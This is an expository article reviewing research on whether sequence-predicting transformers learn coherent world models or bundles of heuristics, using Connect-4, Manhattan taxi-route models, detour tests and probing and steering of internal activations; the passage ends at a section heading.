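# Heuristic bundles and coherent world models in trained sequence predictors

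## What it means for a sequence predictor to have a world model

A sequence predictor is a computer model that learns to predict the next item of a sequence from the items before it. Large language models, which predict the next fragment of a text, are the best-known kind, but the items can also be moves in a board game or turns in a taxi ride. Such sequences usually come from a world, such as a board with pieces on it or a city with one-way streets. A world model, in the loosest sense, is a representation of that world inside the predictor. Researchers disagree about whether training on sequences alone produces such representations, and about what would count as one.

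The idea of a world model is older than artificial intelligence. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces it to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that an organism carries a small-scale model of reality in its head and tries out alternatives on it before acting. Early AI programmers wrote such models by hand. SHRDLU, a program of the late 1960s, could answer questions about a tabletop of blocks, but nobody managed to extend the method to realistic settings. By the late 1980s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on world models. Neural networks revived the subject because a network might form a model during training without anyone writing it.

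### From sequences to states

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations governed by adjustable numbers called weights. In next-token training, the network receives the beginning of a sequence and assigns a probability to every possible next item, or token. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this over millions or billions of examples. The transformer, the dominant design, turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which mixes in information from other tokens in the sequence. The intermediate numbers the network computes while processing a sequence are called its internal activations.

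A network trained to predict moves may also keep track of the board, since doing so is one way to predict moves well. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) uses the term "redescription fallacy" for the conclusion that such a network does nothing except predict tokens, which confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full account of what the system does. Researchers have two main tools for testing whether a particular network tracks the board. A probe is a simple predictor trained to read a fact, such as the contents of a square, from the activations. An intervention edits the activations to see whether the output changes as expected. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, so researchers need an intervention to show that the network uses it. Even a probe's success can mislead, because a powerful enough probe may work out the board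 itself from traces of the move list, as *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (Mitchell, 2025) points out. Researchers therefore prefer probes that are too simple to do this.

Deciding whether a network has a world model requires a description of the world to compare the network with. For board games and street maps, a finite automaton is enough. It has a finite list of states and a rule that, for each state and token, either gives the next state or marks the token as illegal. A state is the set of facts about the world at one moment that determine what can happen next.

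### A random guesser with a 99 per cent record

The next-token test, which studies of chess and Othello have relied on, measures the share of a model's top predictions that are legal in the true world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple game to show how badly the test can mislead.

The game, cumulative Connect-4, is played on an upright grid with seven columns and *n* rows. Two players take turns dropping a disk into any column that still has room. Play continues until the grid is full, even if someone gets four in a row, so a complete game is a string of 7*n* numbers between 1 and 7. Only full columns limit a player's choice, so the state is the number of disks in each of the seven columns.

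A predictor that gives every column a probability of 1/7 at every turn, regardless of earlier moves, contains no information about the board. On a tall grid it would still rarely choose an illegal move, because a move is illegal only when its column is full, which is rare when columns are tall. With 1,000 rows, each column's count can take 1,001 values, from 0 to 1,000, so the share of states with no full column, where every move is legal, is (1000/1001)⁷, or about 99.3 per cent. On the ordinary six-row grid, the share is (6/7)⁷, or about 34 per cent.

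Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered the automaton if, after every possible history, it gives positive probability to all the legal tokens and no others. But a nearly perfect record does not imply that the model has nearly recovered the automaton. The reason lies in a theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode published in the late 1950s. Call two histories equivalent if exactly the same continuations are legal after both. The theorem says that, in an automaton with no redundant states, each group of equivalent histories corresponds to one state. So for any two different states, some continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other, but that continuation may be several tokens long.

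Suppose, for example, that column 1 holds 997 disks on one board and none on another, and that no other column is near the top. All seven moves are legal on both boards, and so are three more disks in column 1. A fourth is legal only on the board where column 1 started empty, so a test that checks only the next token will miss the difference. Vafa and colleagues give a pair of boards whose shortest separating sequence also has four moves, although about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves fail to separate them.

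They therefore propose two tests that look further ahead. Sequence compression takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. For example, a disk in column 1 and then one in column 2 leaves the same counts as the reverse order, so the same continuations are valid after either history. Sequence distinction takes two histories that lead to different states and checks whether the continuations the model allows differ in the right way. A continuation separates two states if it is valid from one but not the other. Recall is the share of the true shortest separating continuations that the model also treats as separating; for the two boards above, the string 1, 1, 1, 1 is one of them. Precision is the share of the continuations the model treats as separating that actually separate the states.

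The random guesser allows everything after every history, so its recall on distinction is zero for every pair of different states. It still scores perfectly on compression, because a model that treats all histories alike also treats equivalent ones alike. A model that had memorised games and treated each order of play as a separate situation could do well on distinction and fail compression, so neither score means much without the other.

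Applying these tests to a real network requires compromises. A network gives every token a nonzero probability, so the tester has to choose a cut-off; Vafa and colleagues mostly count a token as allowed if its probability exceeds 1 per cent. They also cannot check every continuation, so they sample 30 at a time. A sample can miss a disagreement, which can make the compression score too high. A more serious limitation is that the tester must already know the true automaton, which is possible for a game or a street map but not for most of what language models write about.

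### Three definitions

The literature has no agreed definition of a world model. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) distinguishes two overlapping senses of the term, a model for interpreting the present situation and a model for generating possible futures. For sequence predictors, researchers disagree more sharply about where to look for a world model.

Vafa and colleagues' definition uses only the model's behaviour. *W(q)* is the set of token sequences that are legal from state *q*, and *M(s)* is the set that the model can generate after history *s*. The model recovers the world if *M(s)* = *W(q)* for every state *q* and every history *s* that leads to it. This means that all histories leading to the same state must allow the same continuations, and those continuations must be the legal ones. The definition applies to any system that produces sequences, however it works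 inside.

In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) object to that generality. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe perfectly by looking up the moves so far in a table. They think it is unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game, and they add that current debates in the field are about how systems work and whether good performance will carry over to new inputs.

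Their own definition concerns the network's internal activations. They split the network at some layer into an earlier part that turns input into activations and a later part that turns activations into output. The network contains a world model if some simple function, typically a linear one, can compute a simplified description of the world from the activations at that layer. In symbols, φ = *g* ∘ *f*₁ ∘ α, where α maps the world to input data, *f*₁ maps the data to activations, *g* maps the activations to the description, and φ maps the world directly to that description. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network takes in camera images and outputs motor commands. The network meets the condition if a simple function of its activations gives the robot's position on a floor plan of the room.

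On its own, this condition would admit many trivial cases, so Li and colleagues add three more. The world model must be *learned*, meaning that no equally simple function could read it from the raw input. In cumulative Connect-4 this excludes the column counts, since adding up the moves in the input already gives them. Similarly, statistics of which words occur near each other already contain rough traces of geography, so finding a map in a language model's activations does not show that training put it there. The world model must also be *emergent*, meaning that it can't simply be read from the output. And it should be *causal*, meaning that changing it changes the output. Their example is a 2017 network that predicted Amazon reviews character by character and had a single neuron that tracked the writer's mood. Its developers could make the network write favourable or hostile reviews by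 fixing that neuron at different values.

This definition requires a representation of the current state, but not the ability to work out what an action would do. Mitchell, a computer scientist, requires both. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025), she describes world models as "compressed, simulatable models of how aspects of the world work", which capture causes and yield predictions. To show how models differ in strength, she borrows a scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT. A lookup table covers only the questions stored in it. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun, but not where Mercury will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can show Mercury's position tomorrow, but not what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were five per cent heavier. Predicting that requires a simulator that includes gravity.

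The tic-tac-toe table satisfies only the behavioural definition. A network can also satisfy the internal definition but not the rest. Millière and Buckner regard a transformer trained on Othello moves as a paradigm case of a minimal world model, because its activations contain a readable representation of the board that influences its predictions, but they find no evidence that it plays out future moves. They treat global coherence and the ability to simulate "offline" as requirements beyond the minimal notion. That seems the most useful way to arrange the definitions. Compression and distinction are tests of coherence, and Mitchell adds simulation. A *coherent world model* is then an internal representation of states, and of how they change, that gives consistent answers however a state was reached.

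Failures in behaviour do not show that such a representation is missing. A model may take a wrong turn because its map is wrong or because it has lost its place on a correct map. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) argues that behaviour alone cannot settle which, and cites a transformer trained on taxi rides as a case of the second kind. It proposes studying a system's world *modelling* instead of asking whether the system *has* a world model: how it represents an environment, locates itself there and uses both to choose what to do.

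### Heuristic bundles

The main alternative to a coherent world model as an explanation of good predictions is a heuristic bundle, often called a "bag of heuristics", in which many narrow rules, each right in a limited range of cases, together predict well. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) defines this precisely for the task of deciding which of two quantities is larger. It defines a heuristic as a rule that is based on a simple cue and disagrees with the correct rule on at least one pair. A bundle takes a weighted sum of such cues, and the total decides the answer.

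In the example of comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m, the number cue favours the first length because 110 is greater than 1.2, while the unit cue favours the second because a metre is longer than a centimetre. The coherent method converts both lengths to metres and compares 1.10 with 1.20, without using either cue.

Suppose a learner has seen only lengths such as 40 cm, 85 cm, 2 m and 3.5 m, with every centimetre figure below 100 and every metre figure at least 1. Two rules are then enough to tell which of two lengths is greater. If the units differ, the length in metres is greater; if they are the same, the length with the larger number is greater. This bundle of rules gives the same answer as unit conversion on every familiar pair, so no test made up of those pairs could distinguish the two methods. The bundle is also right that 1.2 m is greater than 110 cm, but it wrongly gives 1.2 m as greater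 than 130 cm. Changing the weights would not help, because both pairs have the larger number on the left and the larger unit on the right, yet their correct answers differ. Any rule built only from those two yes-or-no cues must fail on one of them. Adding a rule for numbers above 120 would fix this pair but leave errors on others. The familiar pairs are *in distribution*, or like the training data, and the 130 cm pair is *out of distribution*.

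Real language models show something similar. Sasaki and colleagues tested seven open models, all far smaller than the leading ones, and found that accuracy dropped when the two quantities were close. When one of these models compared metric lengths that were close, the two yes-or-no cues accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in its preferences, while the true difference between the lengths (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 2 per cent. They caution that such a fit summarises behaviour and does not single out one mechanism. The behaviour also depends on how the model answers. A small model that writes out its reasoning often converted the units explicitly.

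Mitchell presents the wider dispute over language models as a choice between these explanations. Older systems gave plenty of reason to suspect that networks relied on heuristics. One network for classifying skin lesions had learned to treat a ruler in the photograph as a sign of cancer, because rulers appeared more often beside malignant lesions in its training data. Another played the video game Breakout well until researchers moved the paddle by a few pixels. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that large language models have overcome this problem, since text is a projection of the world and a network that predicts it accurately must learn a compressed, usable representation of that world. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, credit the models' success more to approximate retrieval from a vast store of memorised text. In a 2022 survey,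 language researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense.

In February 2025, Mitchell judged that there was not yet strong evidence for abstract world models in large language models. She saw some evidence for them in small networks trained on a single domain, such as chess or mazes, but also signs that these networks relied heavily on heuristics. Large language models have improved a great deal since, and Millière and Buckner report that the best now match or surpass people on many hard reasoning problems. That counts against simple memorisation, but less clearly against heuristic bundles, because a network with enough weights can hold an enormous number of rules. People cannot hold so many, and Mitchell suspects that our limited memory, speed and energy push us towards abstract models.

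Predicting legal or plausible continuations is different from reaching a goal, and Beckmann and colleagues treat learning a map and reaching a destination as separate achievements. Robust goal pursuit means still making effective progress towards a goal when circumstances differ from training. Does it require a coherent world model, or can a large enough heuristic bundle support it? If a bundle can, how far from the training data can it do so?

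## Taxi routes through Manhattan: behaviour under detours

A street map is a convenient test world for a sequence predictor because anyone can check a route against it. Vafa and colleagues trained three transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan. Their directions were almost always correct, even between pairs of places that never occurred together in training. But the models allowed different onward routes depending on how the taxi had reached a corner, and their mistakes did not fit any possible map. Two of the three also failed on more than 90 per cent of rides when the testers overrode one move in ten.

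### The streets and the rides

The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each street is a one-way stretch from one intersection to the next, so a two-way block counts as two streets. Each street has one of eight compass labels (N, NE, E and so on), and no intersection has two exits with the same label. The average intersection has just over two exits. Where a turn is legal only for cars coming from one side, the map splits the real crossing into several intersections.

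A ride is a string of tokens: the origin, the destination, one compass direction for each move, and an end token. For example, if every avenue runs north and the first three cross streets run east, west and east, a taxi on the first cross street can reach a point two blocks north and two blocks east with the ride *origin, destination, N, N, E, E, end*. The string does not name the intersections along the way, so the legal next moves depend on where all the earlier moves have led. The state is the current intersection and the destination, because the end token is legal only on arrival. There are about 21 million states.

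The taxi records date from early 2014 and give only the places where passengers got in and out, so Vafa and colleagues had to supply the routes themselves. They built three training sets:

- *Shortest paths* connects each pickup to its drop-off by the shortest route. It has 2.9 million rides, or 120 million tokens.
- *Noisy shortest paths* imitates traffic. It lengthens every street by a random amount, on average the street's own length, and then finds the shortest routes. Repeating this with 50 different traffic patterns gave 31 million rides, or 1.7 billion tokens.
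- *Random walks* makes no use of the taxi records. Each ride starts at a random intersection, takes random legal turns, and has as its destination whatever intersection it ends on. This set has 91 million rides, or 4.7 billion tokens.

Each ride has fewer than 100 directions. The models follow the design of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, but were trained only on these rides. Vafa and colleagues trained models of two sizes on each set and analysed whichever predicted unseen rides better. This was a 12-layer network with 89.3 million weights for shortest paths, and a 48-layer network with 1.5 billion weights for the other two sets.

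### Near-perfect directions

To get a route from a model, the testers gave it an origin and a destination from outside the training set and took its most probable token at every step. Between 96 and 99 per cent of the routes were valid, meaning that every turn was legal and the route ended at its destination. The shortest-path model found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time. For the noisy model, 94 per cent of routes were the shortest under one of the traffic patterns used to make its training data.

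Scores on the next-token test rounded to 100 per cent for all three models, though none was perfect. This is more impressive than the random guesser's score in cumulative Connect-4, because a direction picked at random here would be legal only about 27 per cent of the time, given about two exits per intersection and eight compass directions. A model therefore needs information about the taxi's position to do well. A linear probe on the last layer correctly identified the current intersection for 91 per cent of examples in the shortest-path model, 92 per cent in the noisy model and 99 per cent in the random-walk model, against 10 per cent in an untrained network.

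Had the study stopped there, it would have looked like good evidence that the models had learned the map.

### Two routes to the same corner

In the invented street grid, the moves *N, N, E* and *E, N, N* bring the taxi to the same intersection, one block short of its destination. A model that tracks the state should allow the same continuations after either sequence.

For the compression test, Vafa and colleagues picked a random state and took two random walks backwards from it to get two histories of equal length. The 30 sampled continuations ran to the end of the ride, and the pair failed if even one token fell below the 1 per cent threshold after the second history.

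| Training rides | Next-token test | Position probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Untrained network | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The three models scored about the same on the two usual tests but very differently on the new ones. The random-walk model almost always told different states apart, but half the time it treated two routes to the same state differently.

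The low distinction scores of the other two models are harder to interpret because the test counts any legal continuation as correct, but these models learned from rides that rarely include legal but roundabout moves. After *N, N* in the invented corner, a third *N* is legal, but a perfect route planner would give it almost no probability because the destination now lies due east. Such a planner could have a flawless map and still score well below 1 on recall.

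The compression test is fairer to a model that plans routes, because the shortest route onward depends only on where the taxi is and where it is going. But the test histories are random walks, and a model trained on shortest paths has seen no examples of how to continue after one. In the noisy set, the route so far also gives some information about which traffic pattern applies, so even an ideal predictor might have reason to continue differently after different histories. The random-walk model's score of 0.50 is the clearest evidence of inconsistency in the table, because its training rides were random walks too and the two histories had the same length, so an ideal predictor would have passed every time.

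A score of 0.50 may represent little inconsistency per move. Thirty continuations of 50 moves each would contain 1,500 tokens, and a model that fell below the threshold on only one token in 2,000, independently each time, would fail about 53 per cent of its pairs. When Vafa and colleagues looked only at continuations one move long, the random-walk model scored 100 per cent, so the failures build up over many moves.

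The score also depends on the threshold. A token with a probability of 1.1 per cent after one history and 0.9 per cent after the other counts as a disagreement, although the prediction has hardly changed. In a smaller run with several thresholds, the random-walk model's compression score was 0.16 at a threshold of 10 per cent, 0.46 at 1 per cent, 0.79 at 0.01 per cent and 0.99 at 0.0001 per cent. At the lowest threshold nearly every token counts as allowed, and distinction recall falls to 0.11. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the models are incoherent at every threshold, and indeed no threshold gave perfect scores on both tests. But at 0.01 per cent the random-walk model had a compression score of 0.79 and a recall of 0.97, which are much closer to a coherent model's scores than the headline figure is. The shortest-path model scored 0.36 and 0.29 at the same threshold. Other rules for which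 tokens count as allowed, such as accepting only the few most probable, changed the scores but left the random-walk model ahead overall.

### Drawing the implied map

Scores like these are hard to picture, so Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the city that each model's routes implied. They picked 6,400 random pairs of origin and destination and sampled a route for each. Their algorithm begins with the real intersections in their real positions and no streets at all. It then replays the routes one move at a time:

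1. If the drawing already has a street leaving the current intersection in the stated direction, the taxi follows it.
2. If the drawing has no such street but the real city does, the algorithm adds the real one.
3. If the real city has none either, the algorithm invents one. It considers every intersection within half a mile and picks the one from which it can replay the most of the remaining moves.
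4. If the intersection has no room for another exit (the usual limit is four), or the route ends away from its destination, the algorithm gives up on that route.

The procedure favours the model, since it draws a false street only when a route can't be drawn without one. If every route is valid, the drawing contains only real streets. The random-walk model's drawing was still a tangle, with streets labelled north-west that headed east and others that could exist only as flyovers. Even with false streets allowed, the procedure could not draw 1,987 of the 6,400 routes. Allowing eight exits per intersection and streets up to a mile long reduced that to 1,323.

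Vafa and colleagues tested whether the model had learned the map and only made occasional errors. About 20 per cent of the random-walk model's routes were invalid, so they took valid routes and relabelled one move in 20 per cent of them. This error rate is far higher than in the earlier test because random pairs of intersections are unlike the pairs in the training rides. The map drawn from the corrupted routes was much closer to the real city than the one drawn from the model's routes. Invented streets also appeared when they used 50,000 of the model's routes between more typical pairs, even though over 95 per cent of those routes were valid.

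The control shows that the model's errors are not random slips, but it does not show that the model's map is wrong, because the streets the algorithm adds depend on the kind of error. Suppose someone changes the first move of *N, N, E, E* to S, at a corner with no exit to the south. The best repair is to add a one-block street that leads north but is labelled S, because the rest of the route then works. If a model with a perfect map instead misjudges the taxi's position and continues with directions that would be right for a corner half a mile away, the best repair is a half-mile street that cuts across everything in between. A few hundred such mistakes would produce a tangled drawing even though the model's map is good.

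Vafa later described the result in stronger terms. In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), he said that "the AI is essentially reconstructing the map every time you take a turn", and attributed its successes to countless memorised rules. That would make the model a heuristic bundle, but a model that often loses track of its position could produce the same drawings.

### Forcing the taxi off its route

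The detour test was meant to show whether any of this matters if the directions are nearly always right. A model generates a route as before, but at each step the tester has a fixed chance of replacing its move with another legal one. For random detours, the tester picks a legal move at random. For adversarial detours, the tester picks the legal move to which the model gave the lowest probability. After a replacement, the destination can always still be reached in under 100 moves.

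In the invented corner, the model would again route the taxi *N, N, E, E*. The first N brings the taxi to the second cross street, which runs west. The model outputs N again, but the tester overrides it. The only other legal exit is W, so the taxi goes one block west, and the history now reads *N, W*, with no sign that the tester chose the W. A correct completion is *N, E, E, E, end*. If the model outputs E to go straight back, the ride fails because the street runs west. If it continues with *N, E, E, end*, ignoring the detour, every turn is legal, but the ride still fails because the taxi stops a block short.

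The table gives the share of rides that were valid at each rate of replacement, with standard errors of up to five percentage points.

| Detours | Training rides | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random | Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random | Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
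| Adversarial | Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial | Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial | Random walks | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

With detours, the shortest-path model's completion rate fell from 99 per cent to 69 per cent when the detours were random and 66 per cent when they were adversarial. Unseen shortest-path rides average about 39 moves, so if each move has a 1 per cent chance of replacement, about 68 per cent of rides (0.99³⁹) will contain no detour. On this rough estimate, the model completed the rides without detours and failed on nearly all those with even one.

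A later replication in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) supports this. A new 12-layer model trained on the same shortest-path rides produced 99.3 per cent valid routes and had a compression score of 0.108. With 1 per cent of moves replaced, it completed 69.2 per cent of 1,000 rides.

News accounts have described the test slightly wrongly. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), Vafa says that closing 1 per cent of the streets cuts accuracy to 67 per cent. The number matches the random-detour result in the first version of the paper, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit* (2024), but that test replaced 1 per cent of the moves and closed no streets. A model facing real closures would need to learn that its map was out of date. In this test only the route became unusual,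 and the shortest-path model failed even though everything it could have learned about the streets was still true.

The random-walk model handled detours far better. It completed nearly every ride when a tenth of the moves were replaced, and more than nine in ten when half were. It differed from the noisy model in the kind of ride it was trained on. Size does not explain its advantage, since both models have 1.5 billion weights. Nor does the amount of training, since the noisy model trained on about 8.4 billion tokens over five passes through its rides, and the random-walk model on 4.7 billion in one pass. The MIT article suggests that random data may help by exposing a model to a wider range of possible next steps, and the same paper found a similar advantage for random games in Othello.

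Vafa and colleagues point out that the models' ranking under detours matches their ranking on the two proposed metrics, and take this as support for the metrics. It is some support, but there are only three models, and they differ in what counts as unfamiliar. A ride with a pointless turn is out of distribution for a model trained only on efficient routes. The random-walk model was trained mostly on pointless turns, so random detours are fairly ordinary for it. Its success at 50 per cent replacement is therefore weaker evidence of how it would cope with something new than the same score would be for the shortest-path model.

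This model's performance dropped at 75 per cent replacement, where it completed 74 per cent of rides with random detours and 51 per cent with adversarial ones. The exact size of the drop is uncertain. The first version of the paper gave 80 and 66 per cent, and when Beckmann and colleagues reran the adversarial test on the original model with 10,000 rides, it completed 63.6 per cent. In that run, 25.6 per cent of rides failed on an illegal move, which the model almost never made on undisturbed rides, and 10.7 per cent stopped in the wrong place.

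The compression, map-drawing and detour tests all use only the model's outputs, so they cannot show whether an illegal move came from a wrong map or from losing the taxi's position on a correct one. The position probes do not show this either, because Vafa and colleagues ran them only on rides without detours, where the models rarely went wrong. Separating the two faults requires reading the taxi's position from the model's activations while a ride is going wrong, as Beckmann and colleagues later did with the random-walk model.

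## Inside the taxi model: its map and how it is read

Beckmann and colleagues found an accurate map of Manhattan in the activations of the random-walk model. The model's illegal moves come mainly from a weak or garbled reading of the taxi's position on that map, and most occur on long rides while the taxi is still far from its destination. With the same tests, they found only fragments of a map in the two models trained on efficient routes.

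### Reading the position and changing it

At each move, every layer of the random-walk model produces a list of 1,600 numbers, its activations. Beckmann and colleagues averaged these lists over many visits to the same intersection and subtracted the overall average, which gave them a vector for each of 4,516 intersections. To read the taxi's position on a new ride, they found the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. At layer 18 this gave the right answer 99.7 per cent of the time. It was right on at least nine visits in ten for 99.6 per cent of intersections, and on 78 per cent of visits for the worst one. Finding the nearest average is too simple a procedure to work out a position from a list of moves, so the model must have computed the position itself.

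To test whether the model uses this information, they tried to "teleport" the taxi. Suppose the destination is one move north of intersection X and one move east of intersection T, so a taxi at X should go north. The researchers took a ride that had just reached X, subtracted X's vector from the activations at layer 11 and added T's. If the model uses this representation to choose its moves, it should now output E, for east. In 200 such scenes, the model made the move that was right for T 93 per cent of the time with the edit and never without it. Vectors for random intersections produced that move only 8 per cent of the time. Across nearly 25,000 scenes, the edit worked more than half the time for 94 per cent of the 4,202 intersections they could test. These figures come from vectors at one and a half times their natural strength; at natural strength, the success rate in the 200 scenes was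 about 77 per cent.

The vectors also reflect geography. A linear formula fitted to four-fifths of the intersections predicted the latitude and longitude of the rest almost perfectly (R² = 0.988, against about 0.5 for an untrained network), although the training rides contained no coordinates. Beckmann and colleagues did not test whether the model uses this geographic information.

### Exits and streets

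A map must include the connections between places as well as the places themselves. The researchers first fed each intersection's vector directly into the model's output stage to see which moves it favoured. For 99.4 per cent of intersections, the favoured moves were exactly the legal ones. This shows that the vector encodes an intersection's exits, but not whether it encodes where they lead, so the researchers ran two further tests.

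The steering test replaces the activations from a real ride with averages, which is like giving the model a nearly blank prompt. The researchers add one intersection's vector to these averages, feed in a move such as N, and check which intersection's vector grows most. For 76.6 per cent of 8,934 streets, it was the intersection at the other end of the street. For 93.3 per cent, the correct intersection was among the top five of more than 4,500 candidates.

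The probing test uses activations from ordinary rides. Eight linear probes, one for each compass direction, predict the vector of the intersection that a move in that direction would reach. The researchers fitted the probes on three-quarters of the intersections and tested them on the rest, including on moves the taxi did not make. The probes identified the correct next intersection for 89.2 per cent of legal moves.

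Both tests have weaknesses. Manhattan's regular layout may raise the street probes' scores somewhat, because "one block north" means much the same shift almost everywhere. The steering test intervenes on the model directly, but with an artificial input. In a smaller random-walk model, the steering test's top-five score fell from 59 to 32 per cent late in training, even though the probing score rose from 72 to 83 per cent and the model kept improving at detours. Beckmann and colleagues conclude that a high steering score is good evidence that a model encodes its streets, but that a low score is not evidence against it. The large model scored well on both tests, so the evidence that it encodes streets is good, though a little weaker than the evidence that it encodes intersections.

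### Keeping track of the taxi and heading for the destination

The random-walk model finds the taxi's position mostly by updating the positions it has already computed for recent moves, rather than by adding up all the moves since the origin at every step. On rides of 27 to 34 moves, erasing the position information from all earlier moves reduced accuracy in reading the current position from 99.8 to 14.8 per cent. Keeping only the most recent of these positions restored accuracy to 60 per cent, and keeping the last six restored it to 92 per cent. Erasing the record of which moves the taxi had made had almost no effect. The model therefore carries a running estimate of its state, much as an automaton does, although it uses several past estimates instead of one.

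Several moves are usually legal, so the model also needs a way to choose among them. Beckmann and colleagues sorted activations by the direction of the destination from the taxi's current position and found two dimensions in which the angle gave the destination's bearing, with a median error of 18 degrees. When they fixed this angle at a chosen bearing, the taxi travelled in that direction over the next 12 moves, again with a median error of 18 degrees.

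Removing the compass left the model able to follow streets but much worse at reaching distant destinations. For destinations 18 to 32 moves from the origin, the share of rides that arrived fell from 94 to 23 per cent, while at least 99.5 per cent of moves remained legal. An accurate map and the ability to pursue a destination therefore depend on partly separate mechanisms, and testing only whether moves were legal would have almost entirely missed the loss of the ability to pursue a destination.

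The model can also drive more directly than it normally does. Its routes meander like the random walks it learned from, and for destinations 10 to 25 moves away they were on average 3.7 times as long as the shortest route. Shifting the activations along a single direction cut this ratio to 1.26, while the share of rides that ended at the destination fell only from 95 to 89 per cent.

### How an accurate map leads to illegal moves

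The explanation for the failures depends on superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in small networks trained on artificial data. When one network had to represent five rarely active features in two dimensions, it arranged them like the corners of a pentagon, with neighbouring directions 72 degrees apart. A feature active at strength 1 then also registers at about 0.31 on each of its neighbours, since cos 72° ≈ 0.31. This interference does little harm while few features are active and the network can filter out weak signals.

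The taxi model's intersection vectors are crowded in a similar way. Ninety per cent of the variation among the 4,516 vectors lies in 244 of the 1,600 available dimensions. The angle between an intersection's vector and the nearest other vector averages 48 degrees, so a clear signal for one intersection also registers at about two-thirds strength on the most similar one, though the true intersection still stands out on an ordinary ride.

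Beckmann and colleagues measure two things at every move. The position signal is the strength of the activations along the true intersection's vector. Noise is the stray activity along the vectors of other intersections. An illegal move typically comes about as follows:

1. The ride enters a situation that training almost never included. In the test behind the map drawings, the destination was typically 32 moves from the origin, compared with 9 in rides like the training data. The worst cases are states in which the taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. They make up 0.1 per cent of states on training-like rides and 5.4 per cent in the test, but 57 per cent of the test's illegal moves happened there.
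2. The position signal weakens. It is normally weaker when the destination is far away and stronger later in a ride, but in these states it drops sharply. Improbable routes also weaken it, as do intersections with many similar vectors. Meanwhile noise grows with the number of moves.
3. Noise makes a wrong intersection's vector active, often more active than the true one's.
4. That vector promotes the moves that are legal at its own intersection. If such a move is illegal at the taxi's real position, the model may output it anyway.

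The researchers sorted 1,681 illegal moves by what had gone wrong. They then removed the noise from the activations, kept the signal for the true position, and measured how much the probability of an illegal move fell.

| Kind of failure | Share of illegal moves | What has gone wrong | Illegal probability removed by clearing noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal slip | 25% | A somewhat similar intersection is the most active, but shares few exits with the true one | 80% |
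| Silent slip | 24% | The true intersection is still the most active, but others promote an illegal move | 90% |
| Full corruption | 29% | The most active intersection has almost nothing in common with the true one | 63% |
| Give-up slip | 16% | Late in a ride and far from the goal, a feature that promotes stopping is active and noise is unusually high | 74% |

In nearly all the rest, the model gave illegal moves a total probability below 0.1 per cent, but random sampling happened to pick one.

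Experiments in the opposite direction support the account. Weakening the signal and adding noise to healthy states made the model output illegal moves. When the researchers pushed healthy states towards a wrong intersection, between 18 and 48 per cent of the model's top choices became illegal, depending on the strength of the push, and all of these moves were legal at the wrong intersection. False streets on the model's map would not explain this pattern. The results also do not fit Vafa's description of a model that in effect reconstructs its map at every turn.

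It is less clear why the signal weakens. Replacing only the destination with a more distant one weakened it in 87 per cent of cases. Beckmann and colleagues think the model may have learned this adjustment, but they do not know what purpose it serves.

### Confusing intersections with the same exits

Many confusions do no visible harm, because the model represents intersections with the same exits similarly. This is legal-move grouping, which Beckmann and colleagues call "affordance packing". Manhattan's intersections have 104 sets of legal moves, and 91 per cent of the vectors are closer to the average for their own set than to the average for any other. The model is therefore most likely to confuse intersections where the same moves are legal. If it confuses two intersections that both have exits to the north and east, its next move will be legal whichever one the taxi is at.

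In the map-drawing test, a wrong intersection was the most active on about 1.5 per cent of moves. It typically had all the same exits as the true one when the slip was harmless, but an overlap of only a third when the slip was fatal. After about two-thirds of all slips, the correct intersection was the most active again within five moves, helped by the model's record of earlier positions.

Grouping keeps the next move legal, which is what the next-token test measures, but it does not ensure that the taxi is on course. Beckmann and colleagues trained a smaller random-walk model for 300,000 steps, and it learned which moves were legal long before it became robust to detours. After 1,500 steps, it had the exact set of exits for 87 per cent of intersections, but only 9 per cent of intersections were reliably distinguishable from the rest, and it completed 4 per cent of rides in a severe detour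 test. By step 10,000, it had the exits right for over 99 per cent of intersections but still completed only 29 per cent of those rides. It completed 77 per cent by the end of training, as its representations of individual intersections became more distinct.

### What goes wrong in the detour and compression tests

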